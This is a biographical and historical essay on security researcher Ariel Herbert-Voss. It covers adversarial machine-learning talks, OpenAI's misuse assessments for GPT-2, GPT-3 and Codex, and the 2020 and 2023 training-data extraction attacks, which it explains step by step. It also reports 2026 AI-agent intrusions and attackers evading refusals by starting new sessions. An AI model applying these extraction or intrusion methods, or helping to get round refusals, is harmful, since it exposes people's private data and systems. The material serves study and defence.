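# Ariel Herbert-Voss: security research at OpenAI and the founding of RunSybil

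## Harvard, the AI Village and the route to OpenAI, up to 2019

Ariel (Ari) Herbert-Voss is a security researcher who left a Harvard doctorate in 2019 for OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. He later co-founded RunSybil, whose AI agents (language models that use software tools to take actions over many steps) test companies' systems by attacking them. He began by studying how to attack machine learning systems, and within a few years he was working on what attackers could do with them. Papers, slides and recordings document part of this history. The rest, including nearly everything about his youth and how OpenAI came to hire him, comes from what he told journalists years later.

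A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. In a penetration test, specialists look for vulnerabilities by trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team is a group that plays the attacker against its own organisation or client. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems, which learn from data, and of defences against those attacks.

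The standard example uses a photograph of a panda and a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. An attacker who can inspect the classifier works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the score for "gibbon", then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. Each change is small, but there are thousands of pixels and the effects add up. The classifier now labels the picture a gibbon, while a person still sees a panda. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Herbert-Voss showed the panda to an audience of hackers in 2018, along with photographs of dogs and fried chicken that people at the back of the room would have had trouble telling apart. He explained that the classifier draws a boundary between the dog pictures and the chicken pictures, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves a picture across it.

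### From Utah to Harvard

The only account of his early years is his own, which he gave to Goldman (2026) for the Fortune article *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*. He grew up in Utah and got involved in the online hacker scene in middle and high school, but left it after friends "started getting arrested". He later started a doctorate at Harvard but did not finish it.

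Descriptions of Herbert-Voss's doctoral work differ. According to Goldman, he studied machine learning and ways to make algorithms more efficient. An older speaker biography, InfoconDB's *Ariel Herbert-Voss*, emphasizes breaking machine learning systems and mentions that he ran training courses in practical adversarial machine learning. It dates from his time at OpenAI and still lists him as a Harvard student. His output from these years supports both descriptions.

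The efficient algorithms are easy to find. Herbert-Voss, Hirn and McCollum (2014), in *Computing minimal interpolants in $C^{1,1}(\mathbb{R}^d)$*, a paper they revised in 2016, took up a problem in pure mathematics and turned it into working code. Suppose someone knows the value of a function at a finite number of points, and also its gradient there (its slope in each direction). Many smooth functions fit the data. The task is to find the one whose gradient changes as slowly as possible, or, in the paper's terms, the one with the smallest value of

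$$\operatorname{Lip}(\nabla F) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(y)|}{|x-y|}.$$

Two earlier results made this possible. The mathematician Le Gruyer had found a formula for the smallest achievable value, and Wells had shown how to build a function that attains a given value. For each pair of data points $a$ and $b$, with values $f_a, f_b$ and gradients $D_a, D_b$, the formula uses two quantities:

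$$A = \frac{|2(f_a - f_b) + (D_a + D_b)\cdot(b-a)|}{|a-b|^2}, \qquad B = \frac{|D_a - D_b|}{|a-b|}.$$

The answer is the largest value of $\sqrt{A^2+B^2}+A$ over all pairs. We can check this with a car that must start from rest, cover one unit of distance in one unit of time, and end at rest. Here $A=2$ and $B=0$, so the formula gives 4. This matches the car's motion, since it can make the trip by accelerating at rate 4 for the first half and braking at rate 4 for the second, but would arrive late if limited to lower rates.

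The number of steps needed to go through all pairs grows with the square of the number of points $N$. Herbert-Voss and colleagues also gave a faster method, with work proportional to $N \log N$, whose answer lies within a factor of about 20 of the true one. They then used Wells's construction to assemble the function from quadratic pieces, and released a MATLAB version that could run on a laptop for small problems. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of dimensions. They had not tried the method on real data, though they suggested it could help a scientist plan expensive experiments, such as depositing a thin film in a plasma chamber. Although the paper does not deal with attacks, it shares with his later work the use of optimization, the search for inputs that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, which is also how one finds an adversarial example.

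### Stealing data from a model

Herbert-Voss gave a security talk related to his doctoral research twice in 2018, in Beijing in May and in Las Vegas in August. Both were at the AI Village, a programme within the DEF CON hacker conference. In TIB AV-Portal's *AI VILLAGE* recording of the August version, he says the talk is "related to research that I do as part of my program" at Harvard. This is better evidence than either biography because he was describing his own work while he was doing it.

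He spent only a few minutes on adversarial examples. Attackers and defenders were in an arms race over them, he said, and he thought other attacks mattered more. His concern was the company that offers a model through an API, an interface through which outside programs use a model that stays on its owner's computers. An outsider can then send inputs and read predictions, and this may be enough to steal something. The slides from May, Herbert-Voss (2018), in *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit*, describe three such attacks, each of which he credited to other researchers' papers:

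- In model inversion, the attacker knows a person's name and wants the face. A face recognition API returns a confidence value with each prediction. The attacker keeps altering an image in whatever way raises the confidence for that name, and ends with a picture that resembles a photograph from the training data.
- Memorization is a weakness of neural networks that learn from text, which can retain pieces of it word for word. If the text included private emails, an attacker can search the model's predictions for likely strings in a known format, such as a credit card number.
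- In model theft, the attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains a copy on them.

The defence he recommended was differential privacy. Take two databases, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that are identical except that one of them contains your record. A randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every possible result $C$,

$$\Pr[M(D_1) = C] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) = C],$$

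and likewise with the databases swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, your presence can make no result more than about 11% likelier, so an attacker who sees the result learns little about you. In practice the owner adds noise to the answers and keeps count of how many the system has given, because every answer leaks a little more. He called this count the privacy budget. Once the leak is too large, he joked, the best option is to "burn the database down and start over".

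Adding noise to a model's answers does not stop the memorization attack, he said, because the attacker searches the model's predictions for something already stored inside it, so the protection has to be added during training. A network learns in small steps, each adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors on a random handful of examples. The private version limits how much any one example can contribute to a step, averages the contributions and adds noise before taking the step. Encryption does not stop the attack either, because the schemes that allow training on encrypted data preserve the statistical relationships that the attacker exploits.

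Parts of the talk were imprecise. He told the audience that deep learning is "basically just convex optimization". In a convex problem, going downhill always leads to the lowest point, which is generally not true of training deep networks. He also presented rounding confidence values as an easy form of differential privacy. Rounding hides information, but it involves no randomness and provides no formal privacy guarantee. Neither problem undermines his practical advice to give users as little information as possible and limit the number of queries. In the August abstract, he had also promised his own red-team tools for testing APIs, but he did not present them on stage, and he apologised for having no demonstration of the face recovery attack. He showed a good command of a new area of research more than he presented new results.

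### The AI Village

A village at DEF CON is an area of the conference where volunteers run their own programme on one subject. DEF CON's forum announcement of the AI Village gave two reasons for it: security products such as malware detectors had come to rely on machine learning, and attackers had new kinds of target, such as the image recognition in self-driving cars. The organisers promised workshops for ordinary attendees and a place for researchers to present new work. The AI Village describes itself as a community of hackers and data scientists who want to educate the world about the use and abuse of AI in security and privacy.

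The programme that the AI Village (2018) published for Las Vegas in August 2018 had 25 talks, workshops and exhibits, and two panels. Much of it was about detecting malware. Raphael Norwitz showed how an attacker could change a neural network's behaviour by overwriting its parameters in a running computer's memory. Two items resembled what RunSybil would later sell. Isao Takaesu exhibited Deep Exploit, an automated penetration testing tool that used machine learning to choose its attacks, and Andy Applebaum described CALDERA, a system that plans a chain of attack steps towards a goal. People around Herbert-Voss were thus already working on automating attacks five years before he started the company. The Village has since grown into a regular part of DEF CON, and, according to AI Village's *Events* page, its 2026 edition added a poster track on attacks against AI agents.

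Sources disagree about who founded the AI Village. The biography for Herbert-Voss's August 2019 DEF CON talk calls him its "co-founder and co-organizer", and a later one from his time at OpenAI repeats the phrase. The AI Village's *Leadership Team* page does not list him and credits Sven Cattell, a mathematician who moved into machine learning, with founding it in 2018 and running it since.

The early programmes do not settle the question. AI Village's schedule for Beijing lists Herbert-Voss as speaking at noon on the first day and does not list Cattell. Both men spoke in Las Vegas, Cattell on stickers that fool image classifiers, and neither man's biography mentions founding or organising anything. Other organisers welcomed the audience at the opening of the second year, which is recorded in TIB AV-Portal's *AI Village*. Neither claim comes from a disinterested party, since speakers usually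 supply their own biographies and Cattell still leads work at the organisation whose page names him as founder. Both claims could be loosely true if Cattell started the Village and Herbert-Voss was among those who helped him set it up. The programmes show that Herbert-Voss was there from the first event. The only evidence of a larger role is his own description, although he gave it publicly, at DEF CON, within about a year of the founding.

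By 2019 he had moved to DEF CON's main programme. The abstract of his 9 August talk, *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump* (Herbert-Voss, 2019), argued that most of the popular attacks on AI target the algorithm and neglect the system around it. Using face detection and self-driving cars as his main examples, he proposed to show why this view of the attacker fails in realistic conditions, and to treat the whole chain that collects and processes the data as the primary target. An attacker who can alter images before they reach the classifier doesn't need carefully computed noise. The argument also applies to much of his own talk from the year before. In *BSides/AI Village slide decks*, his colleague rharang (2019) admitted that his own slides on fooling face recognition were "arguably, red-teaming like a chump" and recommended Herbert-Voss's talk to their readers.

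### The demonstrations and the job

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text itself. The company released it in stages, starting with the smallest version, because of worries about misuse. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that his reaction was "this changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that deceiving people online takes a lot of plausible text, and a program that can write it brings the cost of each additional message close to zero.

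Ivan Torroledo had already presented related work at the Village in 2018. His algorithm, DeepPhish, learned from real attackers' past work to generate new phishing attacks that could evade automated detectors. In his team's simulation, it raised one attacker's success rate from 0.69% to 20.9% and another's from 4.91% to 36.28%. DeepPhish was built only to generate phishing attacks, whereas GPT-2 could write about almost anything.

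Herbert-Voss then sent what he calls a couple of hacker demos to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy and later a co-founder of Anthropic. By his account, both men were worried about the misuse of language models and asked him to do security research there. Goldman does not describe what the demos did, and neither Altman nor Clark comments on them in the article. The story is plausible because OpenAI was openly discussing misuse that year, but its only source is Herbert-Voss's recollection seven years later.

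The date he left Harvard is also unclear. He told Goldman that he dropped out once he was convinced that larger models, with more data and computing power, would bring powerful new abilities. His DEF CON biography from August 2019 lists him as a Harvard doctoral student affiliated with the MIT Media Lab and the Vector Institute, and does not mention OpenAI. Conferences collect biographies months ahead, which may explain the omission. But the biography from his OpenAI years lists him as both a senior research scientist there and a member of the Harvard programme. He probably either took the job first and gave up the degree later, or never updated the Harvard entry.

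The title usually given to him is also somewhat inflated. Fortune calls him OpenAI's "first security hire" in its headline but its "first security research hire" in the article. TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave the next day, uses the broader title. A company's security staff protect its own networks, accounts and code, whereas a security researcher in Herbert-Voss's position studied how people might attack or misuse the models. The narrower title is safer because it matches the work that, by his account, Altman and Clark asked him to do.

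## Judging who would misuse GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2020

Herbert-Voss's earliest documented work with OpenAI dealt with misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, and was part of the company's effort to decide how much of GPT-2 to publish. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts as it learns. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In its early announcements, OpenAI gave the sizes of the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million.

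### Releasing GPT-2 in steps

OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, listed four malicious uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware). OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but argued that withholding the large version would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

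In May OpenAI turned this into a procedure called staged release. Before publishing each larger model, staff would consider how people had used the previous one, how easily the new one produced coherent text, and how soon others would match it. Outside partners tested the unreleased models under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

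A weakness of this reasoning is that it can allow a large total increase through a series of models that are each only a little more convincing than the last. The larger measured increase came with the model OpenAI had already released in August. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI reported an earlier Cornell result in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI released the model even though it wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

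Detection offered limited protection. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. If a website received a million genuine posts, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

### Three tiers of threat actor

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could be used to do harm by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a narrower collection of text. They used four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got propaganda consistent with each. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) addressed the separate question of who was likely to try to misuse the model.

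They published the report in August and updated it in November. Herbert-Voss is the fifth of fifteen authors, who are listed in descending order of contribution. The November version lists him at Harvard, with a Harvard email address, although most of his co-authors were at OpenAI. This makes it more likely that he started working with the company before he gave up his doctorate. The authors did not state who did which part, so the assessment can only be attributed to the group.

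A threat actor is a person or group that might carry out an attack. The authors sorted threat actors into three tiers by skill and resources:

- The lowest tier has little of either, and acts out of ideology or curiosity. The authors' example was the trolls who fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, until it posted offensive messages itself.
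- The middle tier can program moderately well and is willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam.
- The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for states.

The team monitored the lower two tiers by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The talk followed the press coverage in February and had declined by the May release. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, only a few announced explicit plans, and the team saw no clear sharing of malicious code. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where malicious groups also organise, but the team thought that working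 such bots into a real operation would be slow. By November they considered the lower tiers a less immediate threat than they had at first.

Forum monitoring reveals little about the top tier, because state-backed groups do not discuss their operations in public. The authors admitted this and thought that governments and specialist companies were better placed to track such groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Their finding of no misuse is therefore fair evidence about amateurs but almost no evidence about states.

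The authors expected the risk to rise if someone built an easy public interface. In 2019 it was still hard to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. They argued that this difficulty gave somebody a reason to solve the problem once and offer the result to everyone through an API. They compared this with the DeepFakes app, which let ordinary users put one person's face on another's body in a video, and with LOIC, a simple program for flooding a website with traffic until it fails. In both cases, a few skilled people built a tool that anyone could use. The authors called such an interface a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

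They also gave up on secrecy because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the small version, so motivated groups could reproduce the larger versions whatever the company did. They could still watch for real misuse, warn those affected, and let their findings influence the timing of later releases.

### The dispute over withholding the model

By then OpenAI had faced months of criticism for holding GPT-2 back. In February the digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before other researchers could examine it, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The company had published only a list of bullet points about the danger, with no rigorous risk assessment behind it. EFF also feared that other private laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish less.

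EFF's sharpest criticism was of OpenAI's claim that its decision was an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a practice from Herbert-Voss's own field, computer security. Under this practice, someone who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker and keeps quiet until there is a fix. EFF pointed out that no maker could fix people's readiness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model.

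Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made a broader argument for release, distinguishing destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, citing an inconsistency in OpenAI's showcase story about talking unicorns, which names the animals after their distinctive horn and then describes them as having four.

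Others were less sure, or disagreed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but did not claim to settle the matter. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), addressed the accusation that the company was seeking hype, but had been "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's unicorn story. In late 2016 the writer had searched a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

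By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that it was possible.

OpenAI replied that the delay had still been worthwhile. In August nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and some other developers, including the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been similarly cautious. The nine months had also given partners time to do their research. When other developers released larger models in the autumn, OpenAI kept to its schedule so there would be one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

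The critics had a good case in February. Six months later, Solaiman and colleagues supplied much of the missing analysis in their report, and in November OpenAI released the full model, which addressed the fear that it would withhold the model indefinitely. Zhang's faith in public awareness seems less justified. In a follow-up study at Cornell, readers who noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

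The argument that defenders need the full model also became somewhat weaker. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had argued for releasing large generators because, in their tests, a text generator was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI got better results from RoBERTa, a model not built to generate text. RoBERTa needed a lot of GPT-2's output to train on, but OpenAI had published a large collection of it in May.

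By 2021 the debate had moved to who should have access. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, but sold access through an API and monitored its customers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarised a discussion of GPT-3, asked how to allocate access while balancing security, fairness and the ability of other researchers to reproduce results. It also left open whether spam for profit or disinformation by states was the greater concern.

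### The GPT-3 threat assessment

Herbert-Voss's role is clearer in the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). According to its contribution statement, he "conducted the threat analysis of malicious use" and Jack Clark advised him. Clark's involvement fits Herbert-Voss's later account of how he came to OpenAI. Herbert-Voss is not among the ten people credited with writing the paper, so someone else may have written up his analysis.

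GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. People found it hard to tell its news articles from human-written ones, which Brown and colleagues called "a concerning milestone". Their list of possible misuses included misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. Many of these require people who can write well enough, and a good language model removes that requirement.

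The evidence on threat actors had changed little since 2019. On forums where people discussed misinformation, malware and computer fraud, the team had found fewer experiments since the first wave of interest in GPT-2, and no successful deployments. Discussion of misuse rose and fell with media coverage. The team concluded that low- and mid-skilled actors were not an immediate threat, but that much more reliable models could change this. To assess the most skilled actors, the team consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the operations that might benefit from language models. The analysts thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at an early stage.

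The paper added an account of attackers' incentives. Attackers favour methods that are cheap, easy and dependable, which is why phishing is so popular. A language model would make phishing cheaper still, but language models were not dependable. The authors imagined a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. If it writes 10,000 posts a day, about 100 are gibberish that could give it away. The operator does not know which 100, so someone has to check all 10,000, and this limits how far the operation can grow. The authors expected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious actors more.

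A month earlier Herbert-Voss, now with an OpenAI affiliation, had been listed as an author on another paper. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for AI developers to support their safety claims with evidence that outsiders could check. Two of its ten recommendations came from security practice. One was that developers run red team exercises to explore how people could misuse their systems, and share their methods and tools. The other was that they try paying bounties to outsiders who find and report bias or safety problems, as software companies do for vulnerabilities. Bounties caught on to some extent, and the programmes cited in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) include one at Twitter and one at the US Defense Department. There is little basis for crediting Herbert-Voss with these proposals, since he is 51st of 59 authors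 in a list ordered roughly by contribution and, according to a note, being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the report.

### The forecast and the misuse of 2025–2026

Both assessments were mainly about text, but much of the misuse security researchers have since documented involves code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, while use for phishing had declined. One state-sponsored group had turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. The percentages are a rough guide, because Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to classify and cannot see misuse of other companies' models.

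Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 assessment listed writing malware or finding vulnerabilities as a likely misuse. Solaiman and colleagues mentioned that GPT-2 could help programmers complete code, but they counted this as a benefit. Anthropic's figures cover only hacking, so they don't show whether AI-written disinformation grew as the authors had feared.

The forecast was more accurate about who would benefit and why. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only highly capable states to build their own attack models before 2027, and everyone else to use models already on the market. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not risen in step with the record number of software fixes. But two months later, three officials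 reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that lets a language model carry out an attack step by step. The developers of these frameworks had intended them for red teams. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers ran them on cheap open models or bought access from illegal API resellers, and that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used Artex, the most prominent framework. Solaiman and colleagues had feared something close to this from an easy interface, though one that produced text instead of intrusions. The NCSC found that the weaknesses under attack were not new, but that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, which also fits the GPT-3 paper's emphasis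 on cost and ease.

Reliability mattered less than Brown and colleagues had expected, at least for hacking. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target, asked the model for a way in and gave it almost no other guidance. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a vulnerability that let it send commands to a database. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers use older models and, if one refuses, try again in a new session. A disinformation bot that posts gibberish may expose itself, so someone has to read its output. A failed break-in usually does the attacker little harm, and the target's response often shows the agent whether an attempt worked, so nobody has to check each one. Failed attempts do leave traces, and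 the NCSC noted that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect.

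## Extracting training data, testing Codex and leaving OpenAI, 2020–2022

At OpenAI, Herbert-Voss also returned to the subject of his 2018 talks, attacks that make a model reveal its training data. InfoconDB's biography from these years describes his work as both breaking machine learning systems "at the algorithmic level" and studying malicious uses of AI. The main result of his work on attacks came in December 2020, when he and eleven co-authors published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020). The paper showed that anyone able to query GPT-2 could recover passages of its training text word for word, including people's contact details.

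### Why a model can leak without overfitting

Many researchers had assumed that the largest language models would not do this because they overfit very little. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind, which suggests that it has memorized answers instead of learning patterns. GPT-2 went through its 40 gigabytes of web text about 12 times, yet its error on that text was only about 10% lower than on new text, so it seemed to have memorized very little.

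This reasoning is flawed because it relies on averages. If a model had memorized one page in 10,000 and did no better on the rest than on new text, its average error would fall by about 0.01%, too little to notice. Carlini and colleagues looked for such memorized pages.

They needed a definition that left out harmless memorization, since a model has to memorize how words are spelled. They called a string $s$ of length $N$ extractable if some prompt $c$ makes it the model's most probable continuation of that length:

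$$s = \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s' \mid c).$$

A string is $k$-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training examples. Eidetic memory is the ability to recall something after seeing it once. For GPT-2, one example is one web page. The MIT software licence appears on thousands of pages, so $k$ is large and it doesn't matter much if the model recites it. A phone number found on a single page has $k=1$, even if that page repeats it many times. A model told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, which would make the sentence count as extractable even if the model hadn't memorized it. The researchers avoided this by using only short prompts.

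Their imagined attacker could send text to the model and see how probable it rated each word, but could not inspect its parameters. Herbert-Voss had described an attacker with the same access in 2018, but that attacker searched for something in a known format. The new attack did not require knowing the format and collected whatever text the model produced. GPT-2 was a convenient target because the model was public and its training text came from public web pages, which limited the harm. OpenAI had never released the collected training text, so the researchers could not accidentally design the attack around it.

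### Picking out the memorized text

The team first generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For the first set, GPT-2 had no prompt and drew each token from its 40 most probable choices, which tended to repeat the same texts. For the second, the team made the choices much more random at the start and returned them to normal over the first 20 tokens, so that GPT-2 could produce an unusual opening and then continue with a text it had memorized. Each sample in the third set began with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages.

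The harder task was to recognise memorized text among 600,000 samples. The authors began with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives to a text's $n$ tokens, each predicted from the ones before it, the perplexity is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[n]{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}}.$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%. The samples with the lowest perplexity included software licences and several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. Many others were repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over, and repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data.

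The solution was to compare perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. One such measure was the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Zlib shrinks repetitive text greatly, but it can't shrink an address much because it has no stored knowledge of anyone's address. If GPT-2 predicts a text easily but zlib compresses it poorly, GPT-2 has probably memorized it. The invented numbers below illustrate this with three samples of equal length. The last column is the logarithm of the perplexity divided by the compressed size, and the sample with the lowest value is the most likely to have been memorized.

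| Sample (all numbers invented) | Log of perplexity | Compressed size in bytes | Log of perplexity per 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", repeated | 0.2 | 40 | 5.0 |
| A stranger's contact details | 0.3 | 600 | 0.5 |
| A newly composed story | 3.3 | 550 | 6.0 |

Ranked by perplexity alone, the repeated phrase comes first. After the division, the contact details stand out by a factor of ten.

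Two other comparisons used smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less capacity to memorize rare passages. Another used the same text in lower case, because removing capitals can make a memorized passage much harder for the model to predict. The last measure used the most predictable stretch of 50 tokens, in case new text surrounded a memorized passage.

With plain perplexity, this made six measures for each of the three sets of samples, or 18 combinations. The researchers took 100 high-ranking samples from each combination, which gave 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the original training data. In all, 604 contained memorized text. The best combination used samples prompted with web-page openings and ranked with zlib, and 67 of its 100 candidates contained memorized text. Ranking by perplexity alone yielded 39 from the same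 set, and 9 and 3 from the other two.

Most of the recovered text was dull, such as news, error logs and licences. But 46 samples named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers got that person's permission before printing a partly masked version. They also extended one sample until GPT-2 had reproduced 1,450 lines of a source code file. Since all of this had been on the public web, the attack exposed few secrets. The researchers were worried about models trained on private text, and about chatbots that might repeat someone's phone number in an unrelated conversation.

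Larger models leaked more training data in a small test based on a single page, which listed Reddit links, some of them many times. Of the 13 links in the paper's comparison, the full GPT-2 reproduced ten, including every link that appeared at least 33 times. The medium-sized version reproduced four and the smallest none.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Herbert-Voss was one of six people who proposed the research question and framed the threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do), and one of three who wrote the code to generate and verify candidates. He also helped write the paper. Other authors devised the definitions and sorted the candidates by hand. Only he and Tom Brown were from OpenAI, which probably helped because the team needed the company to search its training data. The paper also lists him at Harvard, so he still had that affiliation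 at the end of 2020.

The findings also complicated his 2018 advice to use differential privacy during training. Carlini and colleagues still considered it theoretically sound, but warned that it slows training and usually makes models less accurate. It is also hard to apply to web data because it protects one record at a time. If a person's details appear on several pages, protecting each page separately does not protect the person. The researchers also recommended removing repeated passages and filtering out personal information, though they expected to miss some.

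### How much the attack had missed

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) wrote that the 2020 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. That percentage looks like a mistake, because it amounts to about 4,000 bytes of the 40 gigabytes, or fewer than seven for each of the 604 samples. If every sample had been memorized in full, at roughly 1,000 bytes each, the share would be about 0.0015%. Both shares are tiny, and the 2020 authors had themselves said that they were probably finding only a small part of what GPT-2 had memorized.

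The main obstacle had been checking the results by hand. Nasr and colleagues applied much the same attack to nine models whose training data was public, so a program could check the results. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted a match only when at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared in the training data. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. The earlier attack had worked far better than anyone could verify at the time. Larger models again tended to leak more, which is much stronger evidence for the 2020 finding than the original test on a page of Reddit links.

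The model behind ChatGPT at first seemed to be an exception, because existing attacks recovered almost nothing from it. The team then found an attack specific to that model and extracted more than 10,000 training examples for about $200 in query fees. Training the model to act as a helpful assistant had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it. The team told OpenAI and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

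### Testing Codex as a hacking tool

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 misuse assessments had paid little attention to hacking. OpenAI examined it more closely in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code from GitHub. Working from short descriptions, Codex solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems at the first attempt and 70.2% when allowed 100 attempts at each. GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

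The team concluded in its security analysis that the Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". In its tests, Codex could write parts of malicious programs but was poor at writing complete ones. It did poorly at writing code for some common kinds of attack but "had no problem" writing code that encrypts all the files in a directory. It was no better than an ordinary language model at writing phishing messages.

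The team also tried using Codex to find vulnerabilities, but it never did better than simple scanners that check code against fixed rules. These scanners tend to miss flaws that depend on what a program is for, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's records. Chen and colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to become very good at finding these flaws. They limited their reassurance to the models of the day, and the 2026 attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation showed that they were right to do so.

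Codex could also do harm when no attacker was using it. When the team asked it to set up encryption, it often used clearly insecure settings, such as keys that were too short, and models up to ten times larger were not reliably better. Attackers sometimes publish malicious software packages under misspelled versions of popular names. Codex rarely suggested a malicious package unprompted, but when the team typed the beginning of one such misspelled name, Codex completed it.

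As with GPT-3, the team consulted professional threat analysts and watched online forums. They saw enthusiasm for models that write code, mainly for those that anyone could download, but no mention of using them for malware. The most worrying threat the team had identified was malware that constantly rewrites itself to avoid detection. They thought that limiting the number of requests to Codex and monitoring for abuse could manage this threat, but warned that these measures might not keep pace with more capable models.

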